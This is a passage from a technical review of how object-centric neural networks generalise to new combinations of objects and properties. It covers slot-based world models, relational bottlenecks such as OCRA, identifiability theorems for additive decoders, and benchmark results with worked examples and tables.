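The reusable mechanisms scored nine points higher than the next best method on the new templates, but they too lost about 25 points. Unlike in SCOFF, the order of the slots can affect the prediction, because the network updates the slots one after another and each update can draw on the ones before it.

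Researchers now usually call a network that predicts the next state of a scene a *world model*. The closest recent relative of SCOFF is *AXIOM* (2025), a system that is not a neural network and does not use gradient descent. It stores a growing list of simple motion rules, such as falling or bouncing, each of the form

next state = D_l × state + b_l

All the slots share one list of rules. The system chooses a rule for an object using the object's type, its distance from the nearest other object and the player's action. When no existing rule explains what happened, it adds a new one. After only 10,000 steps of practice on each of ten simple games, it scored clearly higher than two leading neural networks in six games, tied for best in two and did worse in two. It needed at most 1.6 million parameters, while one of the networks had 420 million.

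*AXIOM* also tested changes to the objects' appearance halfway through a game. Changing their shape had little effect. When their colour changed, the system treated them as new types and had to relearn their motion, and its score dropped temporarily. Making it identify types by shape alone solved the problem. The motion rules had been available to every slot throughout, but the system had wrongly tied their use to colour, as if only red balls could rebound.

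Robotics researchers have begun to use shared rules of this kind in three-dimensional scenes. *SCOUT* (2026) uses a single model to predict whether each object on a table will move and how far. The system that finds the objects sometimes reports one that does not exist, so *SCOUT* also trains the model to predict no movement for such slots. *ORD-WM* (2026) tests new instances more directly. It takes a recorded scene in which a robot lifts a bowl, replaces the bowl with others the model has never seen, and keeps the robot's movements the same. The model predicted that the gripper would lift two of the new bowls but not a third, whose shape gave the gripper a poor hold. This suggests that the model applies its rule to each bowl's actual shape, but the evidence is a few examples judged by eye.

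### Passing on only comparisons

Some rules concern only how objects relate to one another. In the infant experiment described earlier, "ga na ga" and "wo fe wo" had the same pattern because the first and last syllables matched in both. Such a rule should work for any objects, including unfamiliar kinds. Sharing weights is not enough to ensure this, because a network that receives the objects' features can still learn rules about those particular features.

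The *relational bottleneck* prevents this by withholding the features. The network compares each pair of objects, and its later layers receive only the results. Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, built such a network, called OCRA, for images with several objects. It finds the objects with Slot Attention and computes two vectors for each, z_k for its appearance and m_k for its position. For every pair of objects k and l it then computes

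r_kl = (W_z z_k · W_z z_l) w + W_m m_k + W_m m_l

The dot product in brackets is a single number, and the later layers receive no other information about appearance. The vector w only spreads this number over several units. The positions are included to identify which pair the number belongs to, since the slots come in random order. A transformer then processes all the vectors r_kl and produces the answer.

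For example, suppose a star has the appearance vector (0.6, 0.8) and a moon has (0.8, −0.6). Without the weights, the dot product of two stars is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. Two moons also give 1, while a star and a moon give 0. If training contains only stars and moons, the transformer can learn that 1 means "same". If an anchor with the vector (0, 1) first appears in the test, two anchors also give 1, so what the transformer learned about stars and moons still applies. The dot product acts as a built-in detector of sameness, which the networks in Marcus's experiments lacked.

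Webb and colleagues tested OCRA on four tasks that used 100 different characters as shapes. They trained it on only five of the characters and tested it on the other 95. The network had to judge whether two shapes matched (*same/different*), find the pair that stood in the same relation as a given pair (*relational matching*), complete a set of three shapes (*distribution of three*), and complete a pattern such as ABA (*identity rules*). There were few training examples, with only 40 for same/different.

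*Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024) later improved on OCRA with a modified form of attention. In ordinary attention, each vector receives a blend of the others' contents. In a Slot Abstractor, the objects' appearance determines how much each one contributes to the blend, but the blend contains only position codes and the results of earlier comparisons, so the features are again left out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the unseen characters.

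| Task | Guessing | Slots and a transformer, no bottleneck | OCRA | Slot Abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 50 | 68.5 | 88.0 | 96.4 |
| Relational matching | 50 | 74.0 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| Distribution of three | 25 | 60.6 | 86.4 | 95.2 |
| Identity rules | 25 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 96.4 |

The network without a bottleneck used the same slots as OCRA and scored at least 98% on every task when training included all 100 characters, so its difficulty was with the new shapes, not the tasks. Webb and colleagues also replaced OCRA's dot product with a learned function that also reduced each pair of objects to a single number. Accuracy on relational matching fell to 50.7%, no better than guessing. OCRA's advantage therefore comes from comparing the objects, not just from passing on less information.

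The bottleneck's benefit was less clear on computer-generated images of solid objects. The networks were trained on small and medium rubber cubes in four colours, then tested on large metal spheres and cylinders in four others. OCRA scored 93.3% on relational matching with the bottleneck and 87.5% without it, but on identity rules it scored slightly lower with the bottleneck (77.1%) than without it (78.8%). The Slot Abstractor scored 96.3% on relational matching and 91.6% on identity rules.

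Slot Abstractors can also handle larger scenes than OCRA, which computes a vector for every pair of objects and then uses a transformer to compare these vectors with one another. With 144 slots there are about 20,000 vectors, too many for a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Mondal and colleagues tested the Slot Abstractor on puzzles of this size, in which it had to choose which of eight pictures completed a grid. It scored 91.5% on puzzles of the kind it had trained on. When the test used sizes or colours beyond the range seen in training, it scored only 39.3%, though this was the best result of any method compared. When the test required rules about the colour of shapes and training had included none, it scored 14.3%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. The bottleneck lets a network apply a familiar relation to new objects, but this network could not transfer a rule from one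 property to another.

### Shapes drawn in a new style

Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, doubted that such models had learned abstract relations. They trained six models, including OCRA, on outlines of irregular shapes and tested them on 13 other sets of images, which followed the same rules but looked different. Some shapes were filled in or coloured, and others were arrows, rectangles or plain lines. For comparison, they included ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with no slots. They took three tasks of increasing difficulty from research on animals and infants. They created a fourth, in which a model must judge whether two pairs show the same relation. The table gives average accuracy on the 13 sets, where guessing scores 50%.

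| Task | ResNet-50 | OCRA | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the shape that matches a given one | 65.1 | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| Same or different | 68.9 | 73.9 | 79.8 |
| Do two pairs show the same relation? | 66.3 | 65.4 | 72.3 |
| Find the pair with the same relation as a given pair | 62.6 | 62.5 | 70.7 |

OCRA had a clear advantage on the easiest task but none on the two that require comparing relations. Puebla and Bowers also measured which pixels influenced each answer, and found that most of the models, including OCRA, were influenced mainly by pixels in the objects. These models had separated the shapes from the background but did not reliably apply the learned relation to them. In a further experiment, which did not include OCRA, models trained on nine of the image styles did not generalise well to the remaining four on the harder tasks.

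These results contradict the strongest claims for OCRA, but the two sets of experiments differ in what counts as new. Webb and colleagues trained OCRA's Slot Attention on 180,000 images of other characters before training OCRA on the tasks, so the unfamiliar test characters were drawn in a familiar way. Puebla and Bowers used a version whose vision component had been trained on outline shapes, so the filled shapes and arrows were also new to the component that produces the appearance vectors. The dot product compares only these vectors. If two different objects get nearly the same vector, such as (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), their dot product is 0.96 and the network treats them as the same. Several of the 13 sets make this likely, including one where the two lines in an image differ only in length. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither team tested it.

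Puebla and Bowers had a more serious objection to ESBN, an earlier network with a relational bottleneck by Webb and other colleagues. It had learned to detect identical images rather than identical shapes. When every shape was in the centre of its own image, ESBN learned to tell same from different and then generalised perfectly to all 13 new styles. When the shapes were in random places, it could not learn the task at all. In a further test with images of random noise, changing a single pixel in one of two identical images switched its answer from "same" to "different". OCRA does not depend on matching whole images, since it learned the same task with shapes in random places.

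## When is generalisation to new combinations guaranteed?

An experiment tests a network on a limited number of new arrangements, and OCRA's mixed results show how much the outcome depends on which ones the researchers choose. A theorem can cover all new arrangements, but only for scenes and networks that meet its assumptions. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) proves such a theorem for autoencoders with slots. An *autoencoder* is a network that encodes an image and learns to reconstruct it from the code, as Locatello and colleagues' model does.

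Zhao and colleagues defined generalisation to new combinations as equivariance to replacing objects. Wiedemer and colleagues define it as recovering each object's state from any image, including images that combine states never seen together in training.

### Generators, training sets and decoders

The *generator* f is the true process that turns the states of K objects into an image, x = f(z_1, …, z_K). Each z_k lists the properties of one object, such as its position and colour. A generator is *compositional* if each pixel depends on at most one object at a time. In symbols, if ∂f_n/∂z_k is not 0 for pixel n and object k, then ∂f_n/∂z_j is 0 for every other object j. For example, if nudging the red ball in a given image changes a pixel, then nudging the blue ball does not change that pixel.

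A training set is *slot-supported* if each object appears in each of its possible states somewhere in the set. The set need not contain every combination of those states.

An *additive decoder* draws each slot separately and sums the results:

f̂(ẑ) = φ_1(ẑ_1) + … + φ_K(ẑ_K)

The autoencoder achieves *slot identifiability* if each slot holds all the information about one object and none about the others. The slots may come in any order, and each may encode its object in its own way, for example by measuring height from the top of the image.

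The paper's first theorem gives conditions under which training identifies the slots. The generator must be compositional, and the decoder must draw each pixel of a training image from only one slot. The training states must form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The parts of an object must also share information, as when one half of a ball reveals where the other half is. If two slots each drew half of the ball, both would have to store its position. This is impossible under the theorem's conditions, because the slots hold only as many numbers as the objects have properties. An autoencoder that meets these conditions and redraws every training image perfectly must therefore give each object its own slot.

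### Twenty-eight pairs out of a hundred

Suppose a red ball moves up and down the left side of an image and a blue ball moves up and down the right side. Each can be at one of ten heights, which makes 100 pairs. An autoencoder is trained only on pairs whose heights differ by at most one step. That gives 28 training pairs, 10 with equal heights and 18 with neighbouring heights, and leaves out the other 72.

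Let R(i) be the picture of the red ball alone at height i, and B(j) the picture of the blue ball alone at height j, both on black. The true image of the pair (i, j) is R(i) + B(j). Three of the training pairs combine to give a pair that is not in the training set:

image(1, 2) − image(2, 2) + image(2, 3)
= R(1) + B(2) − R(2) − B(2) + R(2) + B(3)
= R(1) + B(3)
= image(1, 3)

If the slots correctly hold the two heights, the same terms cancel in an additive decoder's pictures. Since the decoder draws the three training pairs correctly, it must also draw (1, 3) correctly. The same argument covers all 16 pairs that are two steps apart. It can then be repeated from those pairs to the 14 that are three steps apart, and so on up to the two pairs that are nine steps apart, covering all 72. A decoder without the additive form could draw the 28 training pairs perfectly and a black image for every other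 pair.

The training pairs also have to be linked by changes to one object at a time. Suppose the training set held only the ten pairs with equal heights. Each ball would still appear at every height, but the decoder could draw both balls from the red ball's slot and nothing from the blue ball's. It would redraw all ten training images perfectly, yet for the pair (1, 10) it would draw both balls at height 1. The definition of a slot-supported set allows this training set, but the proof relies on varying one object while the other stays the same.

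Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result about decoders at about the same time, in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*. Their theorem has a condition that excludes such a thin line of pairs, and it also requires the training states to be connected. If the states fell into two separate groups, slot 1 could hold the red ball in one group and the blue ball in the other. Both theorems concern continuous positions; the ten heights are a simplification.

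Lachapelle and colleagues tested their theory on images of two balls that moved vertically and were never both in the upper half during training. They scored how closely the learned codes followed the balls' true heights, with 100 as a perfect score. On images with both balls in the upper half, the model with an additive decoder scored 89.5, and the one with an unrestricted decoder scored 73.7.

Most object-centric models use the same decoder for every slot. The theorems hold with or without this sharing. They don't cover a blue ball at a height where only the red ball has appeared, because they require each object to take all its states in training.

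### Training the encoder on recombined slots

The decoder can draw the pair (1, 10) if it receives the right slots, but the encoder has to produce those slots from an image unlike any in training. The encoder might locate the red ball and then check for the blue ball only at the same height and the two neighbouring heights. This would work for all 28 training pairs but miss the blue ball in an image of (1, 10).

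The remedy in Wiedemer and colleagues is a *consistency penalty*, which they compute as follows:

1. The encoder turns two training images into slots, such as (2, 3) and (9, 8).
2. The program recombines the slots at random. It may take the red ball from the first image and the blue ball from the second, which gives (2, 8).
3. The decoder draws an image from the recombined slots z'.
4. The encoder turns this image back into slots, and the penalty is their squared distance from z'.

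With ĝ as the encoder, the penalty is the average

L_cons = E ‖ĝ(f̂(z')) − z'‖²

Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction error and this penalty. The encoder that checks only neighbouring heights would miss the blue ball in the image of (2, 8), so the penalty would push it to change. The autoencoder identifies the slots for every combination if the decoder is additive, the other conditions hold, and both terms reach zero. The decoder supplies the additional images, so none have to be collected, but if it drew (2, 8) wrongly, the encoder would learn from a wrong picture.

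### With and without each part

Wiedemer and colleagues tested these ideas on computer-generated images of two flat shapes on a black background. The shapes varied in position, size and colour. In the 100,000 training images, the two shapes always had similar properties, apart from a horizontal offset that kept them from overlapping. The new combinations paired shapes that were less alike.

The experiment modified Slot Attention in three steps. Slot Attention's usual decoder is not additive, because the slots compete for each pixel through their masks, so the first step let each slot compute its mask independently. The second added the consistency penalty. The third replaced the slots' random starting vectors with fixed ones, because an encoder that produces different slots each time it receives the same image has difficulty satisfying the penalty. The table gives scores on new combinations,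 where 1 is perfect.

| Version | Recovering the objects' properties | Redrawing the image |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Slot Attention | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and penalty | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Additive decoder, penalty and fixed start | 0.94 | 0.92 |

All four versions scored 0.99 on both measures for combinations like those in training. Using the additive decoder alone barely helped because the encoder still failed. When the experimenters bypassed the encoder and gave the decoder the right slots, the additive version drew the new combinations well and the usual one did not.

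The experiment did not combine the penalty with the usual decoder, so it does not show whether the penalty works without an additive decoder. The scores also come only from training runs that had separated the objects in familiar images. They therefore measure how well a model generalises after it has identified the slots, not how often it identifies them.

### Occlusion, shadows and contact

Real scenes break the assumptions when one object covers another. Where a red ball partly covers a blue one, the overlapping pixels should be red, but an additive decoder sums the two balls and draws magenta. Slot Attention's usual masks let one slot suppress another, which handles the overlap but makes the decoder non-additive. If the red ball hides the blue one completely, the image doesn't show where the blue ball is, so no encoder can recover its position.

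When one ball casts a shadow on another or is reflected in it, some pixels depend on both balls. Contact can have the same effect, as when a hand changes shape to grip a cup. Solid objects also cannot occupy the same place, so some recombinations of their states are impossible, but the penalty would still train the encoder on them. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that recombining slots at random can similarly produce a scene with two backgrounds.

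Objects that look the same cause a further difficulty. If both balls are red, swapping their positions leaves the image unchanged, so the image does not determine which position belongs to which ball. Lachapelle and colleagues note that their theory excludes this case.

### Interaction asymmetry

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, relax the requirement that the decoder be additive. They start from the idea that the parts of one object affect one another in more complex ways than separate objects do. The front half of a car cannot move without the back half, but the whole car can move without changing the street.

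They grade interactions by their order:

- With order 0, no pixel depends on two objects at once, as in a compositional generator.
- With order 1, a pixel may depend on two objects, but the effect of one does not depend on the state of the other. This is the additive case.
- With order 2, the effect of one object may depend on the state of another, but only in a simple way that a product of their properties can express.

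In general, a generator with interactions of order n between objects is a sum of separate pictures plus a polynomial of degree n in the objects' properties. For the two balls, an order-2 interaction could give a pixel the brightness

p(i, j) = r(i) + b(j) + c·i·j

where r and b are the separate contributions of the red and blue balls and c is a constant. If c is not 0, the earlier argument fails because the terms no longer cancel. But four of the training pairs determine c:

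p(2, 2) − p(2, 1) − p(1, 2) + p(1, 1) = 4c − 2c − 2c + c = c

The brightness for the new pair (1, 3) is then p(1, 2) − p(2, 2) + p(2, 3) − c. So the training pairs still determine the brightness for new pairs if the interaction has this simple form.

Brady and colleagues proved that limiting interaction to order 0, 1 or 2 gives both slot identifiability and correct drawings of new combinations, and conjectured that this extends to higher orders. The earlier theorems for compositional and additive generators are special cases. Edges where one object covers another are still a problem, because the pixels there switch abruptly from one object to the other, which a low-degree polynomial describes poorly.

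Enforcing the exact form would take too much computation for large images, so they approximated it. In their decoder, each pixel draws on the slots through attention, and the model is penalised by the sum of the products of every pair of the pixel's attention shares. This penalty is 0.25 for a pixel that splits its attention equally between two slots, 0.09 for a 0.9 to 0.1 split, and zero for a pixel that uses only one slot. On images of solid objects that reflect one another, this model separated the objects about as well as Slot Attention with its usual decoder (96.5% against 97.0%) and also drew the reflections, which the usual decoder left out. The experiments did not test new combinations.

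*Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead breaks complex concepts into simpler ones that can recombine in similar contexts. Its theory allows relations more complex than additive ones, and the paper proves that data such as paired texts and images can reveal the hierarchy of concepts.

### Decoders are easier to constrain than encoders

Even if the encoder is what fails on new combinations, constraining it directly, without a decoder, is much harder than constraining a decoder, as Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*. The constraint on a decoder concerns how the slots interact, and a designer can write it down without having seen the new images. The matching constraint on an encoder depends on the shape of the set of all possible images, including those absent from training. In the two-ball example, the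 part of the encoder that finds the blue ball should ignore the red ball's pixels, but the red ball covers different pixels in different images.

They tested this on realistic computer-generated images of two animals against a background. The test images paired familiar animals with familiar backgrounds in new ways, and a correct answer had to name both animals and the background. Encoders that learned from labelled images were right on nearly all familiar combinations but on fewer than 0.01% of the new ones. An autoencoder scored 7.9% on the new combinations, and training its encoder further on recombined slots, as in the consistency penalty, raised this to 83.4%. With a less restricted decoder the score was 78.5%, so strict limits on interaction may not be necessary in practice.

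The labelled encoders did handle some kinds of new combination, scoring at least 95.9% on new pairs of animals without any such training. The animals in these images never covered one another, but they always covered part of the background. Encoders pretrained on very large image collections also did much better with new backgrounds, although those collections may have contained similar combinations.

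Recombining slots cannot produce every kind of new combination either. Brady and colleagues could not use it on test images that showed familiar animals with new textures, because each slot held both an animal and its texture. Instead, they used gradient descent to adjust each test image's slots until the decoder's output matched the image. This improved the results but took hundreds of steps per batch of images.

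### Training and tasks

The theorems describe an autoencoder with exactly zero error, but they do not prove that gradient descent will find one. Small errors can also grow on new combinations. In the ten-height example, the shortest chain of training pairs that links the red ball at height 1 to the blue ball at height 10 and changes one ball at a time has nine pairs: (1, 2), (3, 2), (3, 4) and so on up to (9, 10). If each training image is off by at most ε at a given pixel, the drawing of (1, 10) can be off by up to 9ε at that pixel.

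The training objective can affect which solution a network reaches. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports that image generators trained with continuous objectives produced unseen combinations of familiar properties, while one trained to choose among discrete categories did not.

Correct slots do not guarantee correct answers to questions about the scene. If the task concerns one object at a time, such as naming each ball's colour, a network that processes each slot separately will handle new combinations, because the contents of each slot are familiar. But suppose the task relates the objects, and a second network has to output the distance between the balls from their two heights. The answer is 0 or 1 for all 28 training pairs, and the theorems do not guarantee that the network will output 9 for the pair (1, 10).

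*Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (Schwarcz, 2026) studies this problem in a simple simulated world where observations depend on several interacting variables. Because of these interactions, one kind of recurrent network fell short of the best possible performance, and its confidence could diverge from its accuracy. A method that learned the interactions as well as the variables' values did generalise to new combinations. For images, *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) tests whether slots help a second network answer questions about unseen combinations of properties.

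## Do slots or more varied data help with new combinations of visual properties?

Suppose a network is trained on images of red cubes and blue spheres, and is then shown a blue cube for the first time. Slots might help, because they keep the properties of each object together. More varied training images might also help, if they include enough green cubes, blue cylinders and red spheres that colour no longer predicts shape. Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues measured both effects in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, controlling for more possible confounds than earlier comparisons did.

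### Three rendered worlds

They rendered scenes of three to six objects in the style of three existing datasets. An object type here means one full combination of properties, such as a small, rusty metal teapot.

| World | Properties | Object types | Share used in training (easy, medium, hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 8 shapes, 3 sizes, 8 materials | 192 | 80%, 40%, 20% |
| Super-CLEVR | 21 vehicles, 2 sizes, 2 materials, 8 colours, 4 patterns | 2,688 | 10%, 5%, 1% |
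| MOVi-C | 36 household items, 3 sizes | 108 | 80%, 40%, 20% |

They reserved another 20% of the types in each world for the test. The shares for Super-CLEVR are smaller because, with the original shares, networks did as well on new types as on familiar ones. Every training set had 40,000 images, with about 42 questions per image, so the splits differ in variety but not in size.

The images went through one of two large pretrained encoders, DINOv2 or SigLIP2. DINOv2 turns an image into a dense representation of 256 patch vectors with 384 numbers each, or 98,304 numbers in total. For the slot version, Kapl and colleagues trained Slot Attention to compress these into seven slots of 256 numbers each, or 1,792 in total, from which a decoder had to reconstruct the patch vectors. A transformer then received the question with either the patches or the slots and picked the answer. The transformer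 had two layers in its small version and five in its large one.

Two more networks serve as lower and upper limits for comparison. The first received only the question, and the second received the true properties of every visible object instead of an image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new object types, with DINOv2 as the encoder.

| World and split | Question only | Small network: patches | Small network: slots | Large network: patches | Large network: slots | Large network: true properties |
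|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 42.0 | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 99.2 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 41.8 | 58.8 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 73.3 | 97.5 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 41.4 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 76.2 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 45.0 | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 | 93.3 |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 44.9 | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 60.8 | 91.6 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 43.9 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
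| MOVi-C, easy | 48.7 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 96.3 |
| MOVi-C, medium | 47.8 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 84.2 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 48.0 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 78.8 |

With the small answering network, slots changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +12.3 points and helped in eight of the nine cases. The large gains were all in CLEVRTex. With the large network, dense patches were more accurate on every easy split, by 0.8 to 3.5 points, and the slots' lead on the hard splits shrank to 0.0 to 0.4 points.

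The results with SigLIP2 were similar. Slots gained 1.5 to 9.7 points with the small network, while with the large one the differences on the hard splits were +0.9, −0.8 and +0.7. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are better in the harder settings. That holds for the small network, but the large network's results on the hard splits are closer to a tie.

Dense patches may have outperformed slots in some cases because of the number of slots used. Models usually use seven slots for scenes with up to six objects and a background. With eleven slots, the large network scored 85.7% on the easy split of CLEVRTex, 74.3% on the medium split and 56.8% on the hard split. These scores were all higher than with patches, some slightly and others clearly.

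To test whether slots do better only because they give the answering network fewer vectors, Kapl and colleagues added an attention layer that compressed the patches into seven vectors, and trained it together with the answering network. Slots beat the compressed patches in all nine cases with the small network and in seven of nine with the large one, losing by less than a point on the easy and medium splits of Super-CLEVR. Grouping the patches into seven clusters with k-means did far worse, at 52.7% on the easy split of CLEVRTex with the large network. So the way Slot Attention groups the patches matters, not just the number of vectors. However, its slots had an extra round of training on the images of each world, which the dense encoders did not.

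### Why true properties were not enough

The last column of the table shows results for a network that receives a perfect description of every object. Its accuracy on new combinations still falls from 99.2% to 76.2% in CLEVRTex as the training set becomes less varied, and to 67.0% in Super-CLEVR. The network had learned its training task, since it answered at least 97% of questions about familiar types correctly on all three hard splits.

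The small number of object types in training may explain this. One per cent of 2,688 is about 27 types, spread over 21 vehicles, so most vehicles can have appeared in only one or two versions. If every school bus in training was green, the network can answer "what colour is the school bus?" either by looking up the bus's colour or by responding "green" to any school bus. Both methods give the right answer throughout training, so gradient descent gets no error signal favouring the first. The second method fails when a blue school bus appears in the test, even though the word "blue" is in the input.

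The question-only network's scores fit this explanation. On familiar types in Super-CLEVR, its accuracy rose from 48.9% on the easy split to 59.9% on the hard one, because in the hard split a question that mentions one property of an object reveals more about its other properties. On new types, its accuracy stayed at about 44%.

Better vision would therefore fix only part of the problem on the hard splits. At best, an encoder can give the answering network the objects' true properties, and some of the errors arise after that point. In CLEVRTex, increasing the answering network from five layers to 10 or 15 generally did not improve its results on new types either.

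### Earlier tests of slots

Before 2026, the evidence on slots came from simpler images or from tasks that were hard to compare. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) tested whether an unusual object disturbs only its own slot. They trained four kinds of slot model on five sets of synthetic images. They then gave one object in each test image a random new colour or the texture of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or added a triangle to scenes that had never contained one. A small network, the same for all slots, predicted each object's properties.

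The models mostly still separated the objects, and the network read the unaltered ones about as well as before, but it often read the altered object much worse. Retraining the network from scratch on the altered scenes did not significantly help, so the problem was partly in the slot itself, not just in how the network read it. This test differed from one using new combinations of familiar properties, because the colours and textures could themselves be new.

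*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) tested new combinations of visual properties, but in images with a single object. In one experiment, the training images included a pill shape only in the first half of the colour range and other shapes in all colours. The models then had to redraw pills in the missing colours. A model with Slot Attention had an error of 9.76 on these, against 180.34 for an autoencoder that stored the whole image in one vector. Errors below about 20 were hard to see.

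The slot model had more trouble with a heart at angles absent from training. It seemed to recognise the shape and the angle but drew the heart imperfectly. Montero and colleagues suspected that the dip at the top of the heart, when turned to a new angle, is a piece of outline that the decoder has never drawn. To test this, they used pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares, whose outlines consist only of straight lines and right angles. When training left out half of the angles for four of the twelve shapes, the other shapes still supplied lines and corners at those angles. A simplified model with one slot redrew the missing combinations well, with an error of 2.15 against 10.55 for the ordinary autoencoder. It could also redraw three shapes left out of training entirely (2.63), though it did less well when six were left out (6.37).

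Despite this success, classifiers that Montero and colleagues trained to name the shape from the slot's contents did not generalise to the missing combinations. A model can apparently assemble a new picture from familiar corners and edges without having a general code for shape, one that represents "T-shaped" in the same way at every angle. The researchers ran each experiment only once, after finding little variation between runs in preliminary tests.

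The third of these earlier studies, *Imagine the Unseen World* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2023), introduced a benchmark called SVIB that tests rules as well as recognition. A model sees an image of two objects and has to produce the next image by applying a rule, such as swapping the objects' shapes, that stays the same throughout a task. Kim and colleagues first set aside a minimal group of combinations that contains every property at least once, then reserved 20% of the rest for testing. Training used the minimal group plus 60%, 40% or 20% of what remained. The table gives the average error on new combinations for these three levels, using a measure of how different two images look to people.

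| Model | Flat shapes | Plain solid objects | Textured solid objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer on image patches | 0.008, 0.036, 0.233 | 0.058, 0.126, 0.215 | 0.253, 0.261, 0.295 |
| Slots | 0.053, 0.082, 0.183 | 0.060, 0.053, 0.114 | 0.343, 0.336, 0.359 |
| True properties | 0.001, 0.001, 0.006 | 0.011, 0.014, 0.012 | 0.141, 0.144, 0.140 |

With flat shapes, slots were better than patches only at the hardest level. With plain solid objects, they roughly halved the error at the two harder levels. With textured objects, they were worse than patches at every level, and neither method came close to solving the tasks.

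That last result seems to contradict Kapl and colleagues, who found that slots helped most in a textured world. The likely reason is that the slots differed in quality. Kim and colleagues say the failure arose because conventional Slot Attention has difficulty picking out textured objects, whereas the slots in the 2026 experiments grouped patch vectors from DINOv2, which already represents similar things with similar vectors. This explanation is only plausible, because the tasks also differ and the two main models in SVIB differ in more than their slots.

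SVIB also has a version in which training contains only the minimal group, so every circle might be green and tiny, and every triangle blue. Even the network given the true properties failed on this version, because the data don't show whether the rule swaps shapes, colours or sizes. It learned the rule when 20% of the remaining combinations were added.

### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied how much the choice of training images helps an ordinary network, without slots, handle new combinations. Each experiment used two properties, such as a digit and its colour, with n values each, giving n² combinations. They trained the network on k combinations for each value, chosen so that every value appeared equally often, and tested it on the rest. Other features, such as position, varied freely.

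With n = 3 and k = 2, a network is trained on six of the nine combinations. ResNet-50 learned these almost perfectly, but Uselis and colleagues report that its accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on the other three. Its accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78%, to below chance. In the same datasets, its accuracy on the other property often fell by only 3% to 17%.

A network can score below chance if it relies partly on colour to recognise digits. Suppose that red appears with the digits 1 and 2 in training but never with 3. The network can then learn to treat red as evidence against 3, which is always right in training. In the test, every red digit is a 3, so the network has learned to rule out the correct answer.

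More images of the same combinations did little to help. Uselis and colleagues increased the training set fourfold, up to 120,000 images for some datasets, and gaps of 60 to 80 points remained. This alone is weak evidence, because they used k = 1, where each colour always comes with the same digit and no learner could tell the two apart. But they repeated the test with k = 2 on MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects, and again found no benefit from more images.

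Training on more combinations improved accuracy on new ones. With ten digits and ten colours, ResNet-50 scored 66.0% on new pairs when each value had appeared in four combinations and 95.1% when it had appeared in eight, with 60,000 training images in both cases. A transformer trained from scratch scored 71.0% with four combinations and 94.5% with eight. Increasing the number of values also improved the results. These scores are somewhat inflated because Uselis and colleagues used the test results to choose the best point in each training run.

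Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, had reached a similar conclusion for networks that answer questions about images. Their dataset, CLEVR-HOPE, has 29 versions, each of which leaves one combination of two properties, such as rubber cylinders, out of the training images and questions. They mainly tested LXMERT, a transformer that works from objects found by a separate detector. Averaged over the 29 combinations, its accuracy settled at 5 to 6 points lower on questions about the missing combination than on questions about familiar ones, and adding training data did not close this gap.

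The average combines very different results for different kinds of pair. Objects in these scenes come in two sizes, two materials, three shapes and eight colours. The gap settled at 7 to 14 points for pairs such as material and shape, which have 2 × 3 = 6 combinations, but was usually close to zero for pairs that involve colour, which have 16 or 24.

When "rubber cylinder" is left out of training, every cylinder in the training data is metal, and when "rubber cyan" is left out, every cyan object is metal. The training data give equal grounds for a mistake in both cases. But the network has only two other shapes from which to learn that material and shape vary independently, while it has seven other colours from which to learn the same about material and colour. What it learns from those seven evidently carries over to cyan. A value therefore need not appear in many combinations itself if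 enough other values of the same kind do.

Colour might be an easier property than shape or material, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran a further experiment using only colour and shape, with 4, 8, 16 or 24 combinations of the two in training. The gap was again larger with fewer combinations, which supports variety as the cause.

### When properties add up

Uselis and colleagues also examined what changes inside a network as its training becomes more varied. They looked for *linear factoring*, in which the vector for an image is a sum with one term for each property. For an object with colour c and shape s,

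v(c, s) = u_c + u_s

where the vector u_c is the same for every shape and u_s is the same for every colour. If a network has this structure, two combinations per value are enough to work out all the others. Take three colours and three shapes, with k = 2:

| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Seen | Seen | New |
| Green | New | Seen | Seen |
| Blue | Seen | New | Seen |

The vector for the red triangle follows from three of the familiar ones:

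v(red, square) − v(green, square) + v(green, triangle)
= u_red + u_square − u_green − u_square + u_green + u_triangle
= u_red + u_triangle

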